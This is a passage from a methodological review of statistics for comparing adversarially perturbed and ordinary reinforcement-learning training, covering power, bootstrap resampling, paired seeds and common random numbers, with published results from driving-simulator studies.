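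The exact p-value is hard to interpret because the test covered the whole course of training. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of these splits will always produce groups that look very different. The experiment therefore shows that two groups of identically configured runs can look convincingly different, but not how often this happens.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference where none exists. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. A test at the 5 percent level should find one in 5 percent of draws. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which is essentially the run-level calculation used for the ten-run table, found one slightly more often than that. A test based on bootstrap intervals, which reuse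 the observed runs to estimate the uncertainty, found one in about 10 percent of draws. In another comparison of an algorithm with itself, with five runs per group, both tests found a significant difference ($p = 0.031$ for the t-test).

These errors become more likely when a study makes many comparisons. A researcher who tests 20 perturbations that have no effect, each at the 5 percent level, should expect about one to appear to work by chance. Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for each test, such as 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

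### Power

A study with few runs can also miss a real effect. Its *power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. For two arms with separate seeds, a test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power if the number of runs per arm is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_C^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations between runs in the treated and control arms, and $\delta$ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

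With the spread in the ten-run example, the formula gives 8 runs per arm for a 10-point effect, 32 for a 5-point effect, and 198 for a 2-point effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. When the answer is below about 20, adding one or two runs is safer because the formula treats the spread as known.

A study with five runs per arm would have only about a 17 percent chance of detecting a real 5-point effect. The few studies that did detect it would also overestimate it, because with this spread the observed difference usually has to exceed about 10 points, twice the real effect, to be significant. If only significant results are published, readers will see mostly overestimates.

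Colas and colleagues compare two versions of an algorithm that explore in different ways as an example. They first ran a pilot study with five runs of each version to estimate how much scores vary. The versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference was not significant ($p = 0.1$). If the real difference was as large as the observed one, they would miss it 51 percent of the time in a new study with five runs per version, and 19 percent of the time with ten. They ran ten of each and found a significant difference ($p = 0.0037$).

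Those two probabilities apply to a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. For a two-sided test, the chance of missing the effect would be about two thirds with five runs and 30 percent with ten. A study of perturbed training should normally use a two-sided test, because the treatment can make agents worse.

Planning around the difference seen in a pilot is also risky, because the pilot may overestimate the effect by chance, which would make the main study too small. It is better to set $\delta$ to the smallest effect that would matter in practice. For example, if a manufacturer would adopt perturbed training only for a gain of at least 5 points, the study should have enough runs to detect a 5-point gain.

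The pilot's estimate of the spread can also be wrong. According to Colas and colleagues, a standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 6 percent too low on average, and in an unlucky pilot it can be 40 percent too low. In their example, a researcher with such a pilot would plan for 7 runs per arm when the study needed 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main study than the calculated number.

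Occasional failed runs make small pilots even less reliable. With the 30 percent failure rate that Tanaka and Mahmood saw on the pendulum task, all five runs in a pilot would succeed about 17 percent of the time, and the algorithm would then appear to vary little. If perturbed training helps mainly by preventing failures, such a pilot would miss most of what the study is trying to measure.

### Resampling runs and scenarios together

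The calculation for the ten-run table uses one success rate per agent and assumes that these rates roughly follow a bell curve. A *bootstrap* avoids the bell-curve assumption. The researcher draws a new sample from the observed data with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, recalculates the effect for each sample, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

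What the researcher resamples matters as much as it did in the choice between runs and episodes. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed drawing new sets of training seeds and test items together. For a driving study with five runs per arm and 200 shared scenarios, one round would go as follows:

1. Draw five treated runs and five control runs, with replacement.
2. Draw 200 scenarios, with replacement, and use the same list for every agent.
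3. Average the results of the drawn runs on the drawn scenarios, and subtract the control average from the treated average.

If the arms share training seeds, the researcher draws one list of seeds and uses it for both arms.

Sellam and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model, rather than on reinforcement-learning agents. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias by swapping the pronouns in training sentences. One version used the altered text from the start of training, and the other used it only in a final stage. With 25 models of each kind and a test covering 60 occupations, the full treatment lowered the measure of bias from 0.256 to 0.192. The p-value depended on what they resampled:

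| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have reported strong evidence for the full treatment. That would have been reasonable for a claim about these 60 occupations, but not for a claim about occupations in general.

The three p-values are roughly consistent with each other. If the bootstrap results are normally distributed, the first two p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 and 0.041. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.049. A difference of 0.064 with that standard error gives a p-value of about 0.10, not far from the reported 0.132.

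A bootstrap can't make up for having few runs. Resampling the five runs in each arm of the ten-run table gives an interval of roughly −3 to 13 points, about a quarter narrower than the t-test's −5.3 to 15.3. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because five runs seldom include the best and worst agents that the training method can produce. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

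### The 100-seed result

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Position*, that researchers shouldn't rely on bootstrap intervals for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds. They ran eight algorithms on 14 simple environments about 334,000 times per combination, so they knew each algorithm's true average almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often the samples' bootstrap intervals missed the true average. Under two of their ways of weighting the environments, the intervals missed too often until there were at least 50 or 100 seeds per combination. Under another, the intervals were reliable from 10 seeds, but so wide that they could hardly separate the algorithms.

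A comparison of treated and control agents doesn't necessarily need 100 runs per arm. Jordan and colleagues wanted to rank eight algorithms, so all eight intervals had to be correct at the same time. They therefore divided the permitted error rate of 5 percent by 112, the number of combinations. Each end of an interval then depended on roughly the two most extreme of 10,000 bootstrap results, and a small sample gives very little information about such extremes. They also divided each algorithm's score by another algorithm's average, which added uncertainty. A study with two arms and one main outcome needs only one ordinary 95 percent interval and can use a t-test.

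The number of training runs needed depends partly on how closely the options being compared perform. Jordan and colleagues found that identifying the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. This concern becomes more relevant as a study grows, and a researcher who ranks eight kinds of perturbation across a dozen driving tasks faces a similar problem.

### Current practice

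McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They found neither multiple training runs nor any analysis of the variation between runs in 38 of the papers. Another 6 papers dealt with the issue partly, and 22 adequately. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least 5 runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. In the ten-run example, 5 runs would usually be too few to detect a 5-point effect.

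Even 20 runs can be too few. In one experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained agents to find weaknesses in websites and compared two ways of describing the agent's situation to it. Over 20 runs, agents found 75.2 percent of the weaknesses with the original description and 85.3 percent with the improved one. They call the improvement significant, but the 95 percent intervals are wide, at 59.4 to 90.9 for the original description and 76.7 to 94.0 for the improved one. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference is 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 18.

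With large models, even five runs per arm may take too much compute. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to carry out tasks on a computer for the OpenThoughts-Agent project. Their main run took 24 graphics processors about 46 hours. To check how repeatable the training was, they compared three nearly identical runs, which differed in how long they had trained before testing and, in one case, in the learning rate.

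The three models' average scores were within 1.6 points of each other on the main benchmarks and within 2.0 points on a second set. Raoof and colleagues also tested one model twice. Its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. So most of the variation on individual benchmarks was evaluation noise, and more test tasks would have helped more than further training runs. For averages over several benchmarks, the spread between runs was slightly larger than the noise.

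This is the opposite of the ten-run example, but it may not apply to driving agents. All three language models started from the same trained model, whereas agents that start from random weights can diverge more. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6 points.

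Raoof and colleagues used the replicates to judge a larger experiment, in which they trained one model on each of eight sources of practice tasks. They compared the 7.6-point range of the average scores with the 2.0-point range of the three replicates. Eight runs tend to cover a wider range than three, so a fairer comparison is with the range that eight identical runs would cover by chance, about 3.4 points. The best source, which scored 21.7, still stands out. But four of the others scored between 15.1 and 15.6, and with one run each, their order could easily be due to chance.

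## Comparing treated and control agents on the same seeds

Luck in training accounts for most of the uncertainty in the ten-run table, and a *paired comparison* can remove some of it without extra training. The researcher gives one treated agent and one control agent the same seeds, subtracts the control agent's score from the treated agent's, and repeats this with other seeds. Luck that raises or lowers both scores cancels in the subtraction. Simulation researchers call the technique *common random numbers*.

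Suppose the two agents in each row of the ten-run table shared their seeds. The treated agents' leads are then 8, 4, 5, 5 and 3 percentage points. They still average 5 points, but their standard deviation is only 1.87 points, and the 95 percent interval is

$$0.05 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{0.0187}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.05 \pm 0.023$$

or 2.7 to 7.3 points. With separate seeds, the same ten scores gave an interval of −5.3 to 15.3.

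The interval is this narrow because the invented scores in the two arms have a correlation of about 0.97, so a seed that produces a good control agent almost always produces a good treated agent too. The correlation may be much lower in real training runs.

### What the two agents share

Agents can share test seeds, training seeds or both. With the same test seed, both agents start a test episode in the same traffic, so neither has an easier start. In the earlier example, the control agent crashed in 14 of 100 test episodes and the treated agent crashed in 8 of a separate 100, a difference of 6 percentage points, plus or minus 8.6. If both agents instead drive the same 100 episodes, and the control agent crashes in all eight episodes where the treated agent does, their results differ only in the six episodes where the control agent alone crashes. The interval then shrinks to 6 points plus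 or minus 4.7, though it still applies only to these two agents.

A treated agent and a control agent with the same training seed start from the same network and draw the same random numbers when they explore. The treatment is the difference in their training traffic. Each pair therefore gives both potential outcomes for one seed, whereas a medical trial cannot observe both for one patient.

The ten-run example needs both kinds of sharing. Over 200 test episodes, chance shifts each agent's success rate by about 3 points. If the two agents in a pair drove separate episodes, this alone would give their differences a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The interval would be about ±5.2 points and would just include zero.

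### When pairing narrows the interval

Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the standard deviations of the treated and control scores across seeds, and $\rho$ their correlation. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts by which a pair's two scores exceed their arms' averages, the difference varies by $a - b$. Its variance is the average of

$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$$

The averages of the three terms are $s_1^2$, $s_0^2$ and $2\rho s_1 s_0$. Averaging over $n$ independent pairs divides the variance by $n$:

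$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{s_1^2 + s_0^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_0}{n}$$

The last term disappears with separate seeds, so pairing reduces the variance if the correlation is positive, leaves it unchanged if zero, and increases it if negative. The average difference is an unbiased estimate in all three cases.

The table applies the formula to five pairs with the same spread as the ten-run example.

| Correlation | Standard error (points) | 95 percent interval |
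|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.8 | ±2.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | ±5.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | ±8.8 |
| 0 | 4.5 | ±12.4 |
| −0.5 | 5.5 | ±15.2 |

Separate seeds gave ±10.3, so pairing widens the interval when the correlation is zero, even though the variance is the same. Five differences provide less information about the spread than ten separate scores, which raises the t multiplier from 2.306 to 2.776. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.31 with five pairs, or about 0.06 with 22 pairs.

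The correlation also determines how many runs a study needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect with this spread, the usual formula gives 32 runs per arm with separate seeds, 16 pairs at a correlation of 0.5, and 48 pairs at −0.5.

The paired runs are enough to estimate the gain from common random numbers. Sharing seeds doesn't change how much scores vary within an arm, so these runs provide estimates of $s_1$, $s_0$ and $\rho$. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), which tests such methods on models of factories and call centres, repeats a textbook warning that measuring the gain requires running the simulations again without common random numbers, but that is too pessimistic here. The estimate of $\rho$ can be very poor, however. An observed correlation of 0.5 in five pairs is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about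 −0.7 to 0.96.

### Sharma's economic simulator

Sharma measured these correlations in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement. The government could set taxes and spending in both arms, and in one arm it could also pay everyone a basic income. Sharma ran both arms on the same 22 seeds, making 44 runs, and repeated the comparison with three different goals for the government.

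| Government's goal | Correlation, output per person | Correlation, wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Raise output | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Raise output and reduce inequality | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With the combined goal, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same wealth. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if their seeds were unrelated, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018. An experiment with separate seeds would need roughly 20 times as many runs to match the precision of the paired one.

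Pairing helped much less where the correlation was 0.68. With output as the only goal, the interval for wealth inequality was −0.054 to 0.006 with pairing and −0.075 to 0.027 without it. Both intervals include zero, but pairing narrowed the interval about as much as tripling the number of runs would have.

Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government to one of a few distinct tax regimes, and that adding a basic income changes the regime only slightly. With the combined goal, the typical difference in output between runs with and without a basic income on the same seed was about 6 percent of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality, the difference was 50 to 70 percent of that variation, depending on the goal.

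This evidence comes from one economic simulator with one kind of intervention, and perturbed training could easily behave differently. If it works mainly by preventing runs from failing, it helps most on the seeds where control agents do worst, which lowers the correlation between treated and control performance. In the four-seed table that introduced potential outcomes, where seed C's control run collapses, the correlation is −0.87, so pairing those runs would give a less precise estimate than using separate seeds.

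### How shared random numbers fall out of step

Two runs that start with the same seed may still use different random numbers for the same events. Each request for a random number takes the next one in the generator's sequence. If one run makes an extra request, every later event in that run gets a different number from its counterpart in the other run.

This problem can occur in highway-env's intersection task. According to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*, the road and the arriving cars share one random number generator. After each step, the code may propose a new car with a random route, position and speed. It adds the car only if no other vehicle is within 15 metres, and only then randomises the car's driving behaviour. If one agent holds up traffic until a queue blocks the spot where a new car would appear, the code leaves out the car and skips the behaviour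 draw, which shifts all later draws. The two agents then meet different arrivals, even on roads far from the queue.

Some divergence is a real consequence of how an agent drives. If a treated agent brakes earlier, the car behind it must brake too, and that belongs in the measured effect. The shifted random numbers only add noise. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows that such shifts create a causal link the modeller never intended. In its example, vaccinating one person changes whether an unrelated person catches a disease, only because the program no longer draws an incubation time for the first person, which shifts the later draws.

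The estimate of the average effect remains unbiased, since each arm's results are still valid on their own. But the difference between the arms on a single seed no longer isolates the treatment's effect, and the correlation between the arms may fall to zero or turn negative.

One remedy is to use separate random-number generators for the initial weights, exploration and traffic. Patterson and colleagues give the example of two agents whose networks differ in size. If both agents run with a single global seed, the larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights, so the agents begin their first episode in different places. Giving the agent and the environment separate seeds makes both agents begin in the same place.

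Some traffic simulators divide the randomness further. SUMO's *Randomness* page lists separate generators for loading vehicles, random traffic flows, driving behaviour and on-board devices, so that loading a new vehicle doesn't change how earlier ones behave. (SUMO uses the seed 23423 by default, so repeated runs may all test an agent in the same traffic if the researcher forgets to set the seed.) Aimsun's *Random seeds in transport models* explains that whether a driver complies with a traffic-management instruction depends on a random number stored with the vehicle, so the result isn't affected by how many other draws came first.

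Separate streams don't solve the intersection problem, because the skipped draw is itself a traffic draw. Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

$$U_e = g(\text{seed}, \text{label}_e)$$

The function $g$ always returns the same number for the same inputs, and different labels give numbers that behave as if they were independent. For the intersection, a label might be "north entrance, second 12, driver's behaviour". If the car never appears, that number goes unused and the others stay the same.

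A label such as "fifth car to arrive" would bring the problem back, because blocking the fourth car would turn the fifth into the fourth. Buffalo and colleagues stress that software can't choose the label automatically, because the label defines which events count as the same in both runs.

Their paper also suggests a simple test: adding a change that uses random numbers but should have no effect. For example, a researcher could make the agent's program draw one random number per second and ignore it. If the traffic changes, the agent and the traffic share a stream. If the traffic doesn't change, other events may still differ between the runs.

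### How much aligned streams can help

In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) used disease simulations to measure the benefit of giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers, compared with the usual approach of reusing a seed with one central generator. At each time step, their system moves each stream to a fixed position and assigns each simulated person a fixed place in the list of draws.

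One study simulated severe bleeding after childbirth to test a package of treatments that could only reduce deaths. The package sometimes appeared to increase deaths when the simulation used a single random-number generator, but never with aligned streams. When the package reached 10 percent of women, aligned streams cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision by a factor of 38. At 90 percent coverage the factor was only 3, because a larger intervention makes the two simulated populations differ more.

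The benefit can also fade with time. In their simulation of a programme to prevent HIV, estimating the infections averted after 5 years took 24 times as many simulations without aligned streams as with them. The ratio fell to 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50. Perturbed training is often a large intervention that lasts throughout training, so the finished agents may have little correlation even if their streams are perfectly aligned.

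### Shared training seeds can lose their value

Neural network training can itself amplify small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. Changing as little as one weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the same change later in training did not.

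These networks learned from fixed datasets, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data, so a small early difference probably has even more ways to grow. But pairing only requires the two networks' scores to be correlated, and networks with very different weights can perform equally well. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that a shared training seed will help, but not proof that it won't.

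Since training becomes more stable with time, a researcher could train an agent on each seed in the ordinary simulator for a while, copy it, and then perturb the training of only one of the two agents. The two agents' scores might then stay more closely correlated. However, this would estimate the effect of perturbing only the later part of training, which may differ from the effect of perturbing all of it.

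### An audit with shared test seeds

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) uses shared test seeds carefully and states explicitly what conclusions they can support. Liu trained eight agents on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps and earns one point per step. Every policy then faced the same 100 test episodes, with seeds numbered from 20,000,000. The training seeds were all below about 3.1 million, so no agent had practised on a test episode.

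In one comparison, a policy that combined rules extracted from all eight agents scored 42.3 points more per episode than a single agent. Liu calculated a 95 percent interval of 24.0 to 61.9 by resampling the 100 paired differences. This interval describes only variation between episodes. Liu did not estimate variation across training seeds, saying that eight are too few.

The caution is justified because the result depended on the choice of agent far more than the interval would suggest. Liu chose the single agent because it had the highest average return in training, but it scored only 163.7 in the test. Four of the other agents scored the maximum of 500, and the combined policy scored 294 points less than each of them.

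Liu also trained a second agent from every seed, with a rule system that limited the agent's actions to ones it had usually chosen before in similar situations. This is a small test of whether shared seeds keep scores correlated, though it doesn't involve perturbed training. The two agents from each seed were also tested on the same 20 episodes.

| Training seed | Ordinary training | Restricted training | Difference |
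|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 500 | 182 | −318 |
| 29 | 131 | 294 | +163 |
| 43 | 154 | 500 | +346 |
| 71 | 130 | 387 | +257 |
| 101 | 201 | 149 | −52 |
| 149 | 500 | 96 | −404 |
| 211 | 500 | 403 | −97 |
| 307 | 500 | 161 | −339 |

The correlation between the two columns of scores is about −0.49. The average difference is −55 points, with a paired standard error of 102. If the agents had been trained on separate seeds and their scores had the same spread, the standard error would be 84. The restricted agents kept following their rules during this test, which may have affected the result. When Liu switched the rules off and tested the networks alone, the correlation was about −0.06.

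Eight pairs are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, and a correlation of about +0.3 would also fit the data. Still, in this experiment the shared seeds didn't make the comparison more precise.

### From paired scores to a result

The researcher should decide before the main study whether the arms will share training seeds, ideally after measuring the correlation between the arms' results in a pilot. If the arms share seeds, the analysis has to use the paired differences even if the correlation is negative, because treating the arms as independent would then make the confidence interval too narrow. Sharing test seeds is usually worthwhile either way, since it takes no extra work.

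The analysis has four steps:

1. For each training seed, average each agent's results over the shared test episodes and subtract the control average from the treated average. This gives one difference per seed.
2. Average the differences. This is the estimated treatment effect.
3. Calculate their standard deviation $s_D$ and the 95 percent interval $\bar{D} \pm t\,s_D/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is the multiplier for $n - 1$ degrees of freedom.
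4. Check the result with a sign-flip test, which doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve.

Patterson and colleagues prefer the interval to a test alone because it shows the size of the effect. They also recommend plotting the differences. When they compared two algorithms on Mountain Car, the separate learning curves looked almost identical early in training, but the curve of paired differences made the comparison clearer.

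The sign-flip test assumes that perturbed training makes no difference, so the scores in each pair would be equally likely with the "treated" and "control" labels swapped. A lead of 8 points could then just as easily have been a deficit of 8. The researcher recalculates the average difference for every combination of plus and minus signs and counts how many averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

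The differences of 8, 4, 5, 5 and 3 points have $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs. Only all pluses and all minuses give an average as far from zero as 5, so the two-sided sign-flip p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The paired t-test gives about 0.004 for the same data because it also assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which five differences are too few to confirm. The sign-flip p-value can't be lower than 0.0625 with five pairs, so using this test at the 5 percent level requires at least six.

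## What published comparisons have found

Papers on perturbed training usually compare a new perturbation with older ones, so their main results often don't measure the effect against ordinary training. Some also include a control arm, so readers can calculate the effect from the tables. The results vary more than those of the 2021 highway study, where perturbed training helped in every task. In most of the driving experiments, treated agents collided less often, but some left the road more often. In a few experiments, treated agents did worse than control agents even in the conditions they had trained for.

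### Fewer crashes, more cars off the road

Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, compared five kinds of perturbed training with ordinary training in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Every arm used the same 400 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. In the perturbed arms, one of the other cars became an adversary, and the methods differ in how they choose its path:

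- *GOOSE* uses reinforcement learning to find paths that cause critical events. *GOOSE* (2024) tested it on scenarios from a United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems.
- *CAT*, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, draws 32 plausible paths from a traffic-prediction model and picks the one most likely to hit the agent, judging by the agent's last five drives through the scene.
- *SEAL*, from Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, also favours paths that would make the agent brake or swerve, and it lets the adversary react during the drive.
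- *RCG* replaces the scoring rule in CAT or SEAL with one that favours paths resembling real unsafe driving, which it learns partly from surveillance videos of accidents.

The researchers trained each arm with four seeds and tested it in seven settings. Two settings used unaltered scenes, one ordinary and one hard. The other five used versions of the ordinary scenes, each with an adversary from a different method. The table gives averages over the seven settings, in percent.

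| Training | Success | Crash | Left the road | Effect on success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.1 | 39.0 | 24.9 | |
| GOOSE | 31.2 | 37.9 | 30.9 | −4.9 |
| CAT | 36.8 | 28.5 | 34.7 | +0.7 |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4 | 28.6 | 31.0 | +4.3 |
| SEAL | 39.8 | 31.3 | 28.9 | +3.7 |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 | +6.7 |

The three rates in each row add up to 100, so every drive ended in a success, a crash or a road departure. CAT training cut crashes by 10.5 points but raised road departures by 9.8 points, so successes rose by only 0.7 points. A paper that reported only crashes would have shown a 27 percent reduction in crashes. SEAL with RCG did better overall, cutting crashes by 8.3 points while raising departures by only 1.6 points.

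GOOSE-trained agents succeeded less often than control agents in all seven settings, by 2.0 to 6.3 percentage points. Even in the scenarios that GOOSE generated, where they should have had an advantage, they succeeded in 36.3 percent of drives, against 41.0 percent for the control agents. However, the same four agents drove in all seven settings, so these results are much weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be. In the ordinary scenes, the 95 percent interval for GOOSE's effect is about −6.3 ± 12 points.

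The paper's headline result is that adding RCG to CAT or SEAL improved the success rate by an average of 9.2 percent over CAT or SEAL alone, not over ordinary training. This figure is the average of 14 relative gains (two methods in seven settings). In absolute terms, the success rate rose by 3.6 percentage points over CAT alone and 3.0 over SEAL alone, an average of 3.3. The gains over ordinary training were larger, at 4.3 and 6.7 points.

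Even the effect of the best arm, SEAL with RCG, is very uncertain because it was estimated from four seeds. It was 5.7 ± 6.7 points in the ordinary scenes and 6.5 ± 4.1 points against CAT's adversaries.

The control agents did worst on the hard unaltered scenes, succeeding in 29.0 percent of them. Replaying the recorded car's movements succeeded in 97 percent, so nearly all of these scenes were survivable. SEAL training, with or without RCG, raised the success rate to 36.5 percent, while CAT training raised it to 29.5 percent.

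### COSTER: a larger effect in hard scenes

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, propose COSTER, a method that inserts a new car into a recorded scene, touching the agent's car at a chosen moment, and works backwards to find a plausible path to that collision. They trained agents on 1,000 scenes altered in this way and control agents on 1,000 unaltered scenes. They tested both groups in real traffic, using 200 ordinary scenes and a set of hard scenes from the top 20 percent on a danger score. Neither test set contained COSTER's inserted cars, so familiarity with those cars gave the treated agents no advantage.

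| Training | Collision rate, ordinary scenes | Collision rate, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scenes | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| COSTER, one path per scene | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| COSTER, five paths per scene | 0.15 | 0.22 |

For the arm with five paths, the absolute effect is a fall of 2 points in ordinary scenes and 10 points in hard ones. The relative effects are falls of 12 and 31 percent. The interaction, which measures how much more the training helped in hard scenes, is

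$$(0.22 - 0.32) - (0.15 - 0.17) = -0.08$$

or 8 points. The treated agents also left the road slightly less often than control agents in both kinds of scene, and the share of hard scenes they completed safely rose from 30 to 41 percent. They therefore didn't avoid collisions by driving off the road, as the CAT-trained agents in the RCG experiments may have done.

The 31 percent reduction that Kim and Choi highlight comes from an arm with five adversary paths per scene, which gave agents more variety than any other arm. With a single path, the reduction in hard scenes is 8 points, or 25 percent, and the interaction is 6 points. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the additional paths.

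Kim and Choi print a spread beside each average but don't state how many training seeds they used. They follow the training configuration of an earlier study that used eight. If the spreads are standard deviations, eight seeds would give an effect of −10 ± 3 points in hard scenes and −2 ± 1 in ordinary scenes, while three seeds would give −10 ± 6 and −2 ± 2.3. The gain in hard scenes looks solid with either number of seeds, but the interval for ordinary scenes includes zero with three.

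### Why CAT training helped in some studies and not in others

Kim and Choi also trained agents with CAT and found no benefit, as these agents collided slightly more often than control agents (0.33 against 0.32 in hard scenes and 0.18 against 0.17 in ordinary ones). Zhang and colleagues had found large reductions in crashes when they introduced CAT in 2023, and the RCG experiments also showed fewer crashes. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained agents with eight seeds per arm in *Adv-BMT*.

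The table shows the effect of CAT training on the collision rate, in percentage points, in all four studies. "Fixed" means CAT chose the adversary's paths before training, and "adaptive" means it kept choosing new ones in response to the agent's driving.

| Study | Adversary's paths | Ordinary scenes | Dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed | −2.7 | −6.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adaptive | −6.5 | −15.2 |
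| Liu and colleagues | Fixed | 0 | −1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Adaptive | −4 | −8 |
| Stoler and colleagues | Adaptive | −10.5 (average of all seven settings) | |
| Kim and Choi | Apparently fixed | +1 | +1 |

The most likely explanation is that fixed adversaries soon stop being dangerous. CAT aims a fixed path at the route that the recorded car took. Once an agent drives at a different speed or in a different lane, the adversary may miss it entirely. Both studies that tried the two versions found a much larger effect with adaptive paths. Kim and Choi trained on a set of 1,000 scenes from each method, which suggests that their paths were fixed, and their result is close to Liu and colleagues' result for fixed paths. (Liu and colleagues give no control results beside their adaptive ones, so the adaptive row uses the control agents from their fixed-path experiment.)

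The studies differ in other ways that could also matter:

- **The agent.** Zhang and colleagues trained agents from scratch with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous steering and braking, and Liu and colleagues also used TD3. The agents in the RCG experiments first learned driving skills from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then only adjusted their movements.
- **The training scenes.** There were 400 scenes in the first CAT study and in the RCG experiments. Liu and colleagues used 500 ordinary scenes plus one dangerous version of each, so half of their treated agents' scenes were ordinary. Kim and Choi used 1,000 scenes and could generate a CAT collision from only 8.9 percent of the raw scenes they tried.
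- **The test.** For their dangerous scenes, Zhang and colleagues aimed CAT's adversary at each finished agent, which gave CAT-trained agents a familiar hazard. Kim and Choi's hard scenes came from real traffic.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that the treated agents' crash rate was also 6.5 points lower in ordinary recorded traffic. But the agents completed no more of their routes there (72.5 percent against 72.9), which hints at the trade-off that appeared later. Something other than crashes must have stopped or slowed them, and road departures are an obvious candidate. The trade-off was clearer for agents that trained against a simple rule-based adversary. Their crash rate in ordinary traffic fell by 4.3 points, but their route completion fell by 10.5 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overcautious driving.

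Training with Adv-BMT, which Liu and colleagues introduced, lowered collision rates in one study and raised them in another. Like COSTER, Adv-BMT inserts a car at the moment of collision and reconstructs its path backwards, but it places the car at random. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with fixed paths, collision rates fell from 0.14 to 0.11 in ordinary scenes and from 0.30 to 0.25 in scenes with Adv-BMT adversaries. In Kim and Choi's experiments, they rose from 0.17 to 0.20 in ordinary scenes and from 0.32 to 0.38 in hard ones.

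Agents may well learn the wrong behaviour from practising against cars that follow implausible paths, but such paths can't explain the whole pattern. Kim and Choi found that 62 percent of the cars inserted by Adv-BMT crossed the road boundary, compared with 10 percent for COSTER. But SEAL's adversaries left the road more often than CAT's (19 percent compared with 12 percent), and SEAL training still reduced collisions in hard scenes from 0.32 to 0.27, while CAT training did not reduce them.

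Another possibility is that researchers get better results from their own methods because they know how to set them up. CAT and Adv-BMT both did better in the papers that introduced them than in Kim and Choi's comparison, where COSTER performed best.

### The Indoor-Training Effect

The studies above tested whether unusual traffic in training helps with danger in general. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) found many cases where training in a noisy environment doesn't help an agent even in that same environment. The name comes from an analogy with tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes faster indoors than outdoors in the wind.

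They built 60 small game environments, all variations on Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. The games are simple enough for a program to list every possible state, which allowed the researchers to add noise directly to the transition probabilities. If $p_j$ is the original probability that the game moves to state $j$ after a given action, the new probability is

$$p'_j = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,p_j + \delta_j}{|\mathcal{S}| + \sum_k \delta_k}$$

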